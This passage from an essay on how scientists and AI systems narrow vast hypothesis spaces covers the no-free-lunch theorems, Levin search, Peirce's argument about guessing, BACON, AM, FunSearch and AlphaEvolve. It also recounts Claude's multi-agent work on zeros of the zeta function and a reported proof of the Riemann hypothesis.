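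Defenders of the principle can fairly reply that these tasks were easy, and that they expect variety on easy tasks. But the experiments still show that a task may not require a feature even when all 40 successful systems share it. Human scientists, who share a biology and much of their education, could agree for similar reasons, and so could AI systems that learned from human writing. The difficulty of science is a good reason to look for shared functions, but each function still has to pass the problem test.

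### The preference for short theories and proofs

Scientists like short theories, and mathematicians like short proofs. The three tests give a more complicated answer about the preference for simple models than Krenn and Champion's explanation, which would make that preference a human limit.

For theories, the problem test depends on the risk that a bad hypothesis fits the data by luck. Suppose each hypothesis is a string of binary digits, and call a hypothesis bad if it would get at least one in ten new observations wrong. The chance that a particular bad hypothesis matches 100 independent observations is at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. There are only 1,024 hypotheses with 10 digits, so the chance that any bad one among them fits is below 3%. There are about a billion with 30 digits, and by the same calculation as many as 28,000 bad ones could fit. So for machines as well as people,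 a short hypothesis that fits the data is more likely than a long one to *generalise*, that is, to be right about new observations too.

The calculation depends on the number of candidates, though, not their length. A researcher who wrote down 1,024 long hypotheses before seeing the data would have the same protection. When data are limited, the problem requires a prior that favours relatively few candidates. Preferring short ones is a convenient way to do this, and which ones are short depends on the language the researcher writes them in. The calculation also does not show that the truth is simple. Qian and Pehlevan's alternative networks illustrate that the simplest solution can do worse in new conditions.

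None of this applies to proofs. A valid proof of a million lines establishes its theorem as firmly as a valid proof of ten. The problem test gives only a weaker reason to prefer short proofs, which is that any finite researcher needs time and computation to check a proof. Finding a shorter proof also takes work, so it is worth doing only if people or machines will use the proof often enough.

Both cases easily pass the limit test. People can keep very little in mind at once, so a short theory is easier to remember and apply, and a short proof is easier to follow. On 20 November 2026, for example, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. According to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), it consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187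 files. Someone reading one line a second without sleeping would need more than six months to finish it.

Claude and Lean could handle a proof of this length, so it serves as a machine test. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a day after its release. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked the proof, so mathematicians could be sure that the hypothesis was true before anyone had read the whole argument. A proof can be found and verified even if it is too long for a person to follow.

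The length was not mostly padding. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, written for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, that volunteers who tried to shrink the proof by deleting unused code could remove only about 8% of it, and that the trimmed version would not compile. The final argument took up 6.6% of the original, and the rest built the tools that argument needed, including established theories that Lean's library lacked.

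On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Jay reports that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine, while an ordinary computer could compile the short version in one or two hours. Short proofs therefore save work for machines as well as people. Machines may also learn better from them. In a preliminary experiment in *ProofOptimizer* (2025), a language model trained on shortened proofs did 2% better on mathematics problems than one trained on the unshortened versions. The benefit is small, and it doesn't show that a machine would shorten proofs without being asked.

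The rewrite also shows that people don't want shortness for its own sake, since a longer explanation can be easier for them to follow. Sernau's team released a second edition for human readers, with documentation and guides. It has about 300,000 lines, four times as many as the compact edition. Rubinstein is writing a guide in the style of ordinary mathematics, which had reached 265 pages with thirteen steps still lacking a full proof.

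Each part of the preference for simplicity needs its own classification as a requirement or a human limit. An AI physicist with limited data needs some protection against lucky fits, whether or not its theories are short. An AI mathematician can publish a proof too long for anyone to read, but may still want a shorter one if other programs are going to build on it. Classifying the preference as a whole is a common mistake, the *whole-feature error*. In the Riemann case, a reader may conclude from the 17 million lines alone that AI has no use for simplicity, or from the 76,000 alone that every mathematician, human or machine, must value elegance.

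## How large hypothesis spaces are and how far unguided search can reach

A searcher with unlimited computation could try every candidate and would need no guidance. AI systems with enough computing power can do this for some problems, but most problems have far too many candidates to try them all.

### Counting the possible rules

Suppose a chemist wants to know which compounds dissolve in a new liquid, and describes each compound by five yes/no properties, such as whether it contains a metal. There are 2⁵ = 32 kinds of compound. A rule classifies each kind as soluble or insoluble, so there are 2³² possible rules, or about 4.3 billion. With *n* properties there are 2^(2ⁿ) rules. Adding one property doubles the number of kinds, which squares the number of rules.

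The table gives the time needed to try every rule on two imaginary computers, one of them a million times faster than the other.

| Properties | Kinds of compound | Possible rules | Time at 10⁹ rules a second | Time at 10¹⁵ rules a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 4.3 billion | 4 seconds | 4 microseconds |
| 6 | 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 years | 5 hours |
| 7 | 128 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²² years | 10¹⁶ years |

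The size of such a space can be measured in *bits*, where a space of *b* bits holds 2ᵇ candidates. The rules over five properties take up 32 bits, and the rules over six take up 64. A million times as many trials can cover a space only about 20 bits larger, because 2²⁰ is about a million. That is less than the 32 bits the sixth property adds, and a seventh adds another 64.

Five or six properties are very few. In *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (2008), the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky considers forty yes-or-no properties, which is still only five bytes of data. They allow over a trillion kinds of object, and the number of possible rules is more than two to the trillionth power. Yudkowsky concludes that considering them all would take something larger than a human mind or even the observable universe.

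### Ruling candidates out without listing them

The number of experiments needed grows much more slowly than the number of possible rules. A well-chosen yes/no experiment can eliminate half of the remaining candidates, so 32 experiments are enough to pick one rule out of 4.3 billion, and 64 are enough for 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The chemist can test one compound of each kind and write down the results, without listing the rules.

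But as long as every rule is possible, the chemist can't use these experiments to predict anything about a compound of an untested kind. Even after testing 63 of the 64 kinds, the chemist still has two rules left, which give different predictions for the last kind.

A researcher has to favour some rules from the start to make predictions. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a textbook example of a program that learns which days are good for tennis. The program considers only rules that require particular values for some properties and ignore the rest, such as "warm and humid, whatever the sky and the wind". With forty yes/no properties, it can then identify the rule from about 64 well-chosen examples instead of more than a trillion. The restriction also saves computation, because the program can keep track of all the rules that fit the data by storing only the most general and most specific ones.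 But it can never learn a rule like "sunny or warm", which isn't in its hypothesis space.

Kekulé's space of candidate structures for benzene was similarly restricted, to about 200 structures (less than 8 bits), because chemists already had rules about how many bonds each atom forms.

### Molecules, proteins and proofs

Without such rules, the spaces that scientists search are enormous. Chemists often put the number of small drug-like molecules at around 10⁶⁰, or about 200 bits, although estimates differ by many orders of magnitude depending on what counts as drug-like. Proteins are chains of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, so a chain of only 100 has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹³⁰. The space of possible proofs is even larger. If each line of the 76,000-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis had just two options, the number of candidate proofs would have almost 23,000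 digits. The faster computer in the table would check about 3 × 10²² candidates in a year, or about 75 bits.

The size of a space doesn't settle the matter, though, because it may contain many good answers. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the average number of trials for a search that never repeats itself and has no useful knowledge:

(*N* + 1) / (*s* + 1),

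where *N* is the number of candidates and *s* the number of solutions. If one rule in 4.3 billion is right, the search takes about 2.1 billion trials. If a billion billion of the 10⁶⁰ molecules would cure a disease, it takes about 10⁴². But if one molecule in a thousand would do, it takes about a thousand trials, however large the space is. Unguided search is a perfectly sensible method when good answers are common.

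### The no-free-lunch theorem

When good answers are rare, no search method works well on every problem. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved this in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. In their setting, a problem assigns a score to every candidate, and a search method uses the scores it has seen to choose what to try next. Averaged over all possible problems, any two methods that never try the same candidate twice do equally well, even if one of them chooses at random.

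A small example shows why. Suppose there are four candidates and each scores 0 or 1, so there are 16 possible problems. A method tries three candidates and all of them score 1. Two of the 16 problems fit these results, and the fourth candidate scores 1 in one of them and 0 in the other, so the first three scores don't help predict the fourth. For the same reason, a method that moves towards better candidates does no better on average than one that moves towards worse ones.

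Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, argues that a scientist who always chose the theory that predicted new data worst would do just as well, averaged over all possible problems, as one who chose the theory that predicted it best. Testing theories on new data therefore depends on an assumption about the world. No scientist disputes this assumption, but nobody has managed to state it formally.

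A general-purpose researcher, human or machine, could beat random guessing on real problems without contradicting the no-free-lunch theorem, though people sometimes read the theorem as ruling this out. The theorem gives every possible problem equal weight, and real problems are not distributed that way. Igel and Toussaint show that the result requires every reshuffling of the scores among the candidates to be equally likely. This condition fails if, for instance, similar molecules tend to have similar effects.

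Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems also have a lot in common with one another. At most about one in 500,000 possible datasets has patterns that would let a computer store it in even 20 fewer bits, yet real datasets can often be shortened a great deal. In one experiment, they rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to vision neural networks. The networks still fitted the correct labels better than random labels, though the tables had no spatial structure. A broad preference for simple patterns evidently helps with problems that seem unrelated.

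Wolpert replies to such arguments that knowing real problems are not uniformly distributed doesn't tell anyone which method to use. One also has to know how their distribution differs from uniform, and a preference for simplicity is an assumption about that. He is right, but both sides accept that a search succeeds to the extent that its prior matches the problems it is applied to, and they differ on how much anyone can say in advance about those problems.

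Guidance therefore passes the problem test wherever the space is large and good answers are rare. Any finite searcher that reliably succeeds there must use guidance that fits the problem. The theorem does not determine whether that guidance is a chemist's intuition, a formula or a trained neural network.

### What partial answers reveal

A searcher can also get guidance during the search if partly right answers score better than completely wrong ones. Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, calculates how much this matters. With 64 switches and only one correct setting, there are 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible settings, as many as there are rules over six properties. If the score stays at zero until every switch is right, the search takes about 9 × 10¹⁸ trials on average. If the score rises as each successive group of eight is set correctly, the best method needs about 1,000. If it rises with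 each correct switch, 33 trials are enough.

Sometimes a researcher can avoid the search by looking at more than the score. In one of Silva's examples, the switches encode a hidden number, and the first number in the data reveals it. The researcher can then recover the setting of every switch with a few steps of arithmetic each, while a program that used only the score would need those 9 × 10¹⁸ trials.

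Silva also proves a limit on how much built-in knowledge can help a search by score. Under certain conditions, each bit of knowledge removes at most one bit of search, so it at most halves the number of candidates left to try. On a 200-bit problem that met the conditions, a computer able to search 75 bits would need at least 125 bits of knowledge. That fits in 16 characters of text, but they have to be the right ones. The conditions are strict. They include that only one program is correct and that the score registers only complete success, so many scientific problems will be easier.

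### Levin's universal search

In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin published a search method that works on any problem with a verifier and that is, in one sense, as good as possible. It runs every possible program at once and checks whatever they produce. Short programs get more of the computer's time, with the share halving for each extra bit of length. A program *A* that is ℓ bits long therefore gets about 1/2^ℓ of the time. If it would take time *T* to solve the problem on its own, the search as a whole takes at most about

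2^ℓ × *T*.

The multiplier in Levin's search stays the same however large the problem gets, which is why theorists admire the method, but in practice it is usually enormous. If the shortest good program is 100 bits long, about a dozen characters, and runs for one second, the search could take 4 × 10²² years to find it. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes a later method that cuts the multiplier to 5 but adds a fixed amount of time, which can be huge because the method has to find both the fast program and a proof that it works.

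Experience can make the multiplier much smaller. A mathematician who already knows a technique can refer to it by name instead of spelling it out, and a program with a library of useful parts can do the same. If such a library shortened the 100-bit program to 20 bits, the search would take 12 days. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, prove more generally that the greatest possible speed-up doubles with every bit of information that past data share with the solution. They also prove that a system under no time pressure can solve everything by brute force without learning, so knowledge is required only because time is finite. However, their theorems assume a reliable verifier, which many scientific questions lack.

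Levin thinks that people may have something close to an ideal version of universal search. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, based on a 2021 talk, he argues that brains must have an efficient, general way of guessing, because they evolved for jumping in trees and yet can prove Fermat's Last Theorem. People also largely agree about which ideas are neat and which are cumbersome. He admits that this is just a feeling. Mathematicians also spend years learning techniques that shorten the search, so their success doesn't show how much of the ability is built in. Claude has now helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so brains can't be the only things with an efficient way of guessing.

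### Do people guess right too often for chance?

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had made a similar argument more than a century earlier. In a 1903 lecture quoted in *Peirce's Vera Causa of Guessing* (Turrisi, 2005), he imagined a physicist who meets a new phenomenon. It could depend on the positions of the planets, or on something the dowager empress of China said a year ago. Peirce said there are trillions of trillions of such hypotheses, yet the physicist gets close to the right one within a dozen guesses.

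Singling out one hypothesis from a trillion trillion takes about 80 bits of information, and a dozen guesses supply fewer than 4 of them. The other 76 must come from another source. Peirce thought that they came largely from instinct, because the human mind developed under the laws of nature and so tends to think in nature's patterns. In *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses* (posted in 2013), he finds this instinct proved in two areas, the workings of mechanical forces and the ways in which people and some animals think and feel. One would expect evolution to have helped in these areas, but not with the behavior of electrons, which our ancestors never needed to guess.

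Peirce's own evidence for the instinct is weaker than his arithmetic. In an experiment he ran with the psychologist Joseph Jastrow, people compared slightly different pressures on a finger. Even when they were sure they felt no difference, their forced guesses were right three times out of five. That is better than chance, but each guess gives only about 0.03 bits of information. Peirce also recalled picking out the man who had stolen his watch from about twenty waiters, after a short chat with each. A random pick had a 5% chance of being right, and he wrote the story down in 1907, 28 years after the theft.

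An obvious objection is that physicists have learned to ignore the planets, rather than doing so by instinct. Peirce replied that there hadn't been time, since even 200,000 years of science would be less than a hundred-thousandth of the time needed to find a first theory by chance. But this assumes that the early theories were as hard to find as the later ones. If a crude theory is easy to find and makes the next one easier, knowledge can build up quickly, as in the example of the groups of eight switches. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a more complete account, in which evolution stores useful information in genes and each generation adds to it through education, experience and culture. On this account, Peirce is right that the guesses are not made by chance, but instinct is only one of their sources. A machine could get the same information from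 other sources.

Yudkowsky applies this reasoning to Albert Einstein. According to a popular story, a journalist asked Einstein what he would do if astronomers' observations of the 1919 solar eclipse disagreed with general relativity, his theory of gravity. Einstein replied that he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky thinks this was less arrogant than it sounds. Singling out one hypothesis from a hundred million takes about 27 bits of evidence, even if the choice is called a hunch. A test that lets through only one false hypothesis in a million would still leave a hundred candidates. So to write down the right equations, Einstein must already have had enough evidence to pick them out. It would be a strange coincidence if he had only just enough, so he probably had enough to be confident.

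Selection explains some of Einstein's success, since we remember him and not the theorists who were wrong, but it can't explain much of it. If ten thousand theorists had guessed at random, picking the best guess would have supplied only about 13 bits of information, and general relativity surely needed more than that. Much of the information was in a few general requirements, such as that the equations should hold in any system of coordinates and agree with Isaac Newton's theory where gravity is weak. Together with one or two others, these requirements leave a single family of equations with one adjustable constant.

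The step to confidence is less reliable. A prior can bring a hypothesis to someone's attention without any observation in its favour, and a good prior feels the same as a bad one to the person who holds it. In 1867 the physicist William Thomson proposed that atoms were vortices in the ether, which physicists then thought filled space. Many British physicists found the theory beautiful, but by the early 1890s most had abandoned it.

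### Is human discovery itself blind?

Some psychologists think discoverers don't know where to look. Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that all real gains in knowledge come from *blind variation and selective retention*, in which people produce ideas without knowing which will work and keep the ones that do. Blind variation doesn't have to be random. A radar beam that sweeps the sky in a regular pattern is blind in Campbell's sense because the pattern doesn't depend on where the aircraft are. Campbell accepted that people use knowledge to shorten their searches, but he argued that this knowledge had to come from earlier blind trials and that going beyond it requires new ones.

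Dean Keith Simonton developed the theory and looked for evidence in scientists' careers. He found that the scientists with the most influential papers also tend to have the most papers that nobody remembers, and that a scientist's proportion of successes doesn't reliably rise with experience. If scientists could tell in advance which ideas would succeed, we would expect them to get better at it. Darwin's notebooks are also consistent with this, since he filled them with theories he later abandoned.

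This is good evidence that scientists can't foresee which of their papers will matter. It is much weaker evidence of how they found the ideas, because ideas go through a great deal of selection before publication, most of it in the author's head. A chemist who can't tell which of ten plausible compounds will work may still have done extremely well to narrow 10⁶⁰ possibilities to those ten. Peirce compared guesses in science to variations in Darwin's theory, but according to Turrisi he denied that the guesses of someone like Galileo were merely lucky. Simonton's later work treats blindness as a matter of degree, which seems right.

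The number of ideas a researcher can try limits how much of the search can be blind. A thousand blind tries can cover 10 bits, and a million can cover 20. Knowledge, or feedback from partial successes, has to supply the remaining bits. Campbell could reply that this knowledge began with blind variation, and he would be correct about the part that comes from evolution. But evolution had billions of years and built on each small improvement. His theory explains how guidance can arise from an unguided process, but a new researcher, human or machine, still needs that guidance.

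### Where exhaustive search has worked

In 1981 Stephen Wolfram had a computer run every rule for updating a row of black and white cells in which a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colour combinations, and each rule assigns black or white to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. One of them, rule 30, produces patterns so complicated that Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, says he had never imagined they would be there. If the rules had depended on five cells instead of three, there would have been 4.3 billion of them.

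Wolfram later used enumeration to look for the simplest universal Turing machine, a minimal computer that can carry out any computation. The record since the early 1960s had been a machine with 7 internal states and 4 symbols. His search found one with 2 states and 3 symbols, and a proof that it is universal followed in 2007. The search was feasible because a universal machine happened to exist among the smallest ones. There are only about 3 million machines with 2 states and 3 symbols, compared with about 10⁴⁹ with 7 states and 4 symbols. Wolfram writes that he could never have worked out this machine himself. When the space is small enough, a search without a prior has the advantage that it can find things everybody's prior would have ruled out.

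Silva's system, OMNIS, shows roughly how far a search for short programs can get without outside knowledge. It looks for programs that generate a given sequence, and a program counts only if it is shorter than the data and predicts terms the system hasn't seen. OMNIS combines enumeration with some deduction. It succeeded on 606 of 2,095 distinct sequences, including one from Wolfram's rule 30. Many of its failures came when no short program was within its reach or when it ran out of time.

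In mathematics, exhaustive search can settle a question even when the space looks too large to search. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether one can colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that this is possible up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ (a number with more than 2,300 digits) ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825, but the computer had to check only about a trillion cases. This took 800 processors two days and produced a 200-terabyte proof.

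The computer did not have to check every colouring individually, because one failure can eliminate many at once. Once 3, 4 and 5 are all red, the colours of the other 7,822 numbers no longer matter, so a single check rules out 2⁷⁸²² colourings. Symmetry removed more cases, and the program used rules of thumb to choose which numbers to colour first so that contradictions would appear early. The search was exhaustive, but these methods guided it.

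In all these cases, people had also decided what to search. *Artificial intelligence for science* argues that this choice is the harder part of discovery, and gives the example of STAHLp, the program that rediscovered oxygen. Its makers gave it two relevant facts and a language in which oxygen could be an ingredient of other substances. Chemists in continental Europe before Antoine Lavoisier didn't think air took part in chemical combinations, so the right answer wasn't in their hypothesis space, and searching that space faster would not have helped them. The chemist with the new liquid has the same problem on a smaller scale. Leaving out one of six properties cuts the number of possible rules from 1.8 × 10¹⁹ to 4.3 billion, which saves more work than a computer a million times faster would. But if that property affects whether a compound dissolves, the remaining rules don't include the true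 one.

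## How AI systems narrow the search

Any program that makes a discovery in a large search space must have had guidance from somewhere. People supplied nearly all of it in the earliest discovery programs, while later systems got more of it from their training.

### BACON and Kepler's third law

In the late 1970s Pat Langley wrote BACON, a program that looks for formulas in tables of numbers, and went on to develop it with Herbert Simon and others. Three of its rules are enough to find Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's average distance from the Sun, *D*, to the time it takes to go round once, *P*:

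- If a quantity has the same value in every case, propose that as a law.
- If two quantities rise together, try dividing one by the other.
- If one quantity rises as another falls, try multiplying them.

The table gives distances as multiples of the Earth's and times in years.

| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
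| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

*D* and *P* rise together, so BACON tries *D*/*P*. That ratio falls as *D* rises, so the program multiplies it by *D* and gets *D*²/*P*. This product rises as *D*/*P* falls, so the program multiplies the two and gets *D*³/*P*², which is the same for every planet.

BACON found the law in three tries, but an unguided search would have needed only about 16 on average if it tried whole-number powers of *D* and *P* from −3 to 3 in random order. That range gives 48 formulas, and two of them are right (*D*³/*P*² and its inverse). In 1990 Yulin Qin and Simon gave 14 people the same kind of data without telling them what the numbers represented, and four of them found the law.

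Critics of BACON objected that its makers had already done the hard part by choosing the variables and the data. If an astronomer had recorded ten quantities for each planet, including brightness and colour, there would be about 280 million formulas of the same kind. Choosing *D* also requires some knowledge of astronomy, because nobody would tabulate distances from the Sun without believing that the planets go round it. Johannes Kepler had Copernicus's theory and Tycho Brahe's observations, and still took years to find the law. BACON shows that simple rules can find a formula once someone has reduced the problem to two columns of numbers.

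### AM and the language it was written in

Douglas Lenat's 1976 program AM started with about a hundred concepts, mostly to do with sets, and about 250 rules of thumb for altering concepts and judging which were interesting. It had no table of data and no fixed goal. One rule was to look at extreme cases. Once AM could list a number's divisors, this rule led it to the numbers with very few of them, and so to the primes. It went on to conjecture that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, although it could not prove anything. After that, AM kept defining new concepts, but they became increasingly dull.

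Lenat at first blamed the rules, which suited sets better than numbers. In 1984 he and John Seely Brown gave a different explanation. AM stored its concepts as short programs in the language Lisp and altered them to make new ones. One program tested whether two lists were equal by comparing their first items and then doing the same with the rest. Without the comparison of items, the program tested only whether the lists had the same length, which is a step towards the idea of number. Lisp grew out of mathematical logic, so a small change to a short Lisp program often gives another meaningful piece of mathematics, but a small change to a long one nearly always gives nonsense. Much of AM's guidance had therefore come from Lisp, and that guidance ran out as the programs got longer.

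Lenat's program AM may have depended on people even more than he thought. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna complained in 1984 that his descriptions of AM did not match the program, and that some of its rules looked tailored to particular discoveries.

### FunSearch

Language models can make sensible changes to fairly long programs because they were trained on a great deal of human-written code. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used this ability in FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that they applied to the cap set problem.

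The card game Set is a small version of the problem. Each of its 81 cards has four features with three options each. Three cards form a set if each feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. A cap set is a collection of cards that contains no set, and the largest has 20 cards. Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be when the cards have more features, and they have exact answers only for up to six features. With eight features there are 6,561 cards.

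FunSearch works like this:

1. People write a verifier, which scores a cap set by its size. They also write a skeleton program, which builds a cap set by adding cards in order of priority and skipping any that would complete a set. The rule that assigns priorities starts out trivial.
2. FunSearch picks two of the priority rules it has stored, favouring high-scoring and short ones, and asks the language model to write an improved version.
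3. The verifier runs the new rule. FunSearch discards the rule if it crashes or produces something invalid, and otherwise stores it with its score.
4. The system returns to step 2. It keeps the stored rules in separate groups so that one early success doesn't take over. Every four hours it empties the worse half of the groups and restarts each from a good rule in a surviving group.

With eight features, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 cards, beating the previous record of 496. It used on the order of a million samples from the language model, and only 4 of 140 runs succeeded. Even if every run had used a million samples, those 140 million trials would account for only about 27 bits of the search space, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues put at around 3^1,600, or more than 2,500 bits.

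The skeleton accounted for much of the difference, because it guarantees that every result is a cap set and leaves only one short rule to find. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also give a lot of credit to searching for programs rather than for the objects themselves. Objects mathematicians care about tend to have a pattern, so a short program can often describe them. In a related problem, a few lines of code generated a collection of 237,984 vectors.

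The team believes that the language model used little of the problem's context and mainly supplied varied, working code with occasional interesting ideas. Their results did not depend much on which model they used, as long as it had been trained on enough code.

People also guided the search while it was under way. FunSearch raised a lower bound on the rate at which cap sets grow as features are added, from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read its program and noticed that it treated the coordinates symmetrically, in four groups of three. When they restricted the search to symmetric solutions, the bound rose to 2.2202. This second gain was more than four times as large as the first, though the researchers could notice the symmetry only after FunSearch had produced a readable program.

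### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's 2025 successor to FunSearch, uses the same loop with stronger language models. It can rewrite whole files of several hundred lines, and it needs thousands of samples, while FunSearch needed millions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the system on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short in others.

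Researchers mostly had AlphaEvolve write programs that search for an answer, rather than programs that output one directly. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far, and is scored on the best construction it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates. Programs that explore widely tend to do well early in a run, and those that make fine adjustments tend to do well later.

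Georgiev and colleagues also tested a weaker language model, which cost about a fifteenth as much for input and a thirtieth as much for output. On a fairly easy problem about an inequality, the weak model needed about twice as many calls as the strong one, so the strong model's prior was better by about one bit. The weak model was still the cheapest way to beat the published record, at a few dollars in total. On a harder problem, about Nikodym sets, the weak model never found the most elaborate constructions. Extra trials can apparently make up for a worse prior on easy problems, but much less well on hard ones. Runs that used only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in a weak one, perhaps because the weak one made different suggestions.

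In the paper that introduced AlphaEvolve, Novikov and colleagues (2025) removed parts of the system one at a time. Results got worse when the system had only a small language model or could no longer build on its earlier programs. Removing the language model entirely leaves genetic programming, an older method in which people must design suitable random changes for each kind of problem. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of the same type that equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems, so the approach doesn't depend on one company's version.

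People still choose the problem and write the verifier, and reports differ on how much work this takes. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem in a few hours or less. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Problems from published mathematics often come with an obvious score, which may explain some of the difference.

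The score also has to reflect partial success. AlphaEvolve works best when small improvements raise the score smoothly, and it sometimes performs poorly when they don't. Romera-Paredes and colleagues considered proofs outside FunSearch's scope because it is unclear how to score a partly correct proof.

### Claude and the zeros of the zeta function

In August 2026 Claude made progress on a problem of this kind without a graded score. The Riemann zeta function has infinitely many zeros (inputs at which it equals zero) that carry detailed information about the prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis is that all of these zeros lie on one line, the critical line. Nobody had proved it, but mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of these zeros are on the line.

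Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and one copy of Claude spent a day and a half directing about 60 others. Together, the two sessions used 31 million output tokens. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it raised the bound from 41.6% to 67.2%.

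Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, Claude's account of the second session, reports that two subagents had the key ideas, 30 made attempts that failed or went unused, and another 13 checked arguments. The coordinator asked nearly all the research subagents to test their ideas on functions or number systems that resemble the real ones but violate the hypothesis. An argument that works equally well for these can't prove the hypothesis, so one test can eliminate a whole family of ideas.

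The successful line of work began when a subagent failed to construct an object whose existence would have proved the hypothesis. A quantity that had to be positive was negative along a fifth to two fifths of the stretch of line the subagent examined. Twelve hours later, after Sumner asked for more ideas, the coordinator proposed using the negative values. It told a new subagent, E2, to study a matrix that can be computed from the primes. The plan was to count the matrix's negative eigenvalues (numbers that summarise how it behaves) and so limit how many zeros could be off the line.

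E2 found no negative eigenvalues at all in the ranges it computed, so the plan was useless. It then counted the positive ones. Zeros off the line come in pairs, and each pair adds at most one positive eigenvalue, as does each zero on the line. From the primes, E2 worked out that there are at least 75 positive eigenvalues for every 100 zeros, in the long run. If *k* of the 100 zeros are on the line, the others form (100 − *k*)/2 pairs, so

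*k* + (100 − *k*)/2 ≥ 75,

which means that *k* is at least 50. At least half of the zeros are therefore on the line, which already beat the record.

The coordinator first responded, "my prior is that it's wrong". It sent three subagents to look for errors independently, and they found one gap and a way to repair it. Sumner then told the coordinator to push the result to two thirds.

The figure of two thirds was familiar from 1973, when the mathematician Hugh Montgomery showed that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, at least two thirds of the zeros are simple, meaning not repeated. If a zero occurs *m* times, then 2*m* − *m*² is 1 for a simple zero and 0 or less for any other, so adding this up over all the different zeros gives at most the number of simple ones. For every 100 zeros counted with repeats, the values of *m* add up to 100, and Montgomery showed that the values of *m*² add up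 to at most about 133. So at least 200 − 133 = 67 are simple.

A subagent named E2-pairs found a matrix inequality that makes the same step work even when some zeros are off the line, and proved it in five lines. The coordinator had recommended a different approach. A more efficient weighting, which number theorists had used since the 1970s, brought the figure to 67.2%. *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Claude, 2026) shows that this share of the zeros is both simple and on the line, and a Lean version confirms the proof.

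Much of the mathematics came from earlier papers. Anthropic says the result combines work by Aryan, and by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, with a 2000 paper by Bombieri. Aryan and the Baluyot group showed that Montgomery's calculation with primes does not need the Riemann hypothesis. Bombieri had observed that negative eigenvalues count the pairs of zeros off the line. Claude's inequality supplied the missing step, a way to handle the positive and negative contributions together. In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard says the problem needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide".

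The two subagents with the key ideas looked nothing up. Claude reported that no step of the argument came from a downloaded paper, and that the subagents either recalled or derived the mathematics they needed. E2 named the Baluyot paper's four authors from memory, and the subagents checking its work then found the paper online. We can't tell from the logs how much of an idea came from training, so Claude may have taken more from the literature than it could report.

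Claude compiled the account from logs made at the time, so as evidence it is closer to a laboratory notebook than to a memoir. But it has gaps at the most interesting points. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found*, an annotated transcript of E2's work, leaves out the model's private reasoning, and E2 had been nearly silent for 37 minutes when it wrote down the idea of counting positive eigenvalues. A reader can see when the idea appeared and what E2 had tried before, but not how E2 arrived at it.

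Sumner's messages were mostly encouragement. He did set the target of two thirds, though the coordinator had guessed three minutes earlier that he would ask for it. He also suggested the starting points for three of the early attempts, all of which failed.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, which supersedes the bound. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) mention in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that by September someone had reached the same bounds with a different method, so even the new idea was not the only way to reach them.

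### The search for high-rank elliptic curves

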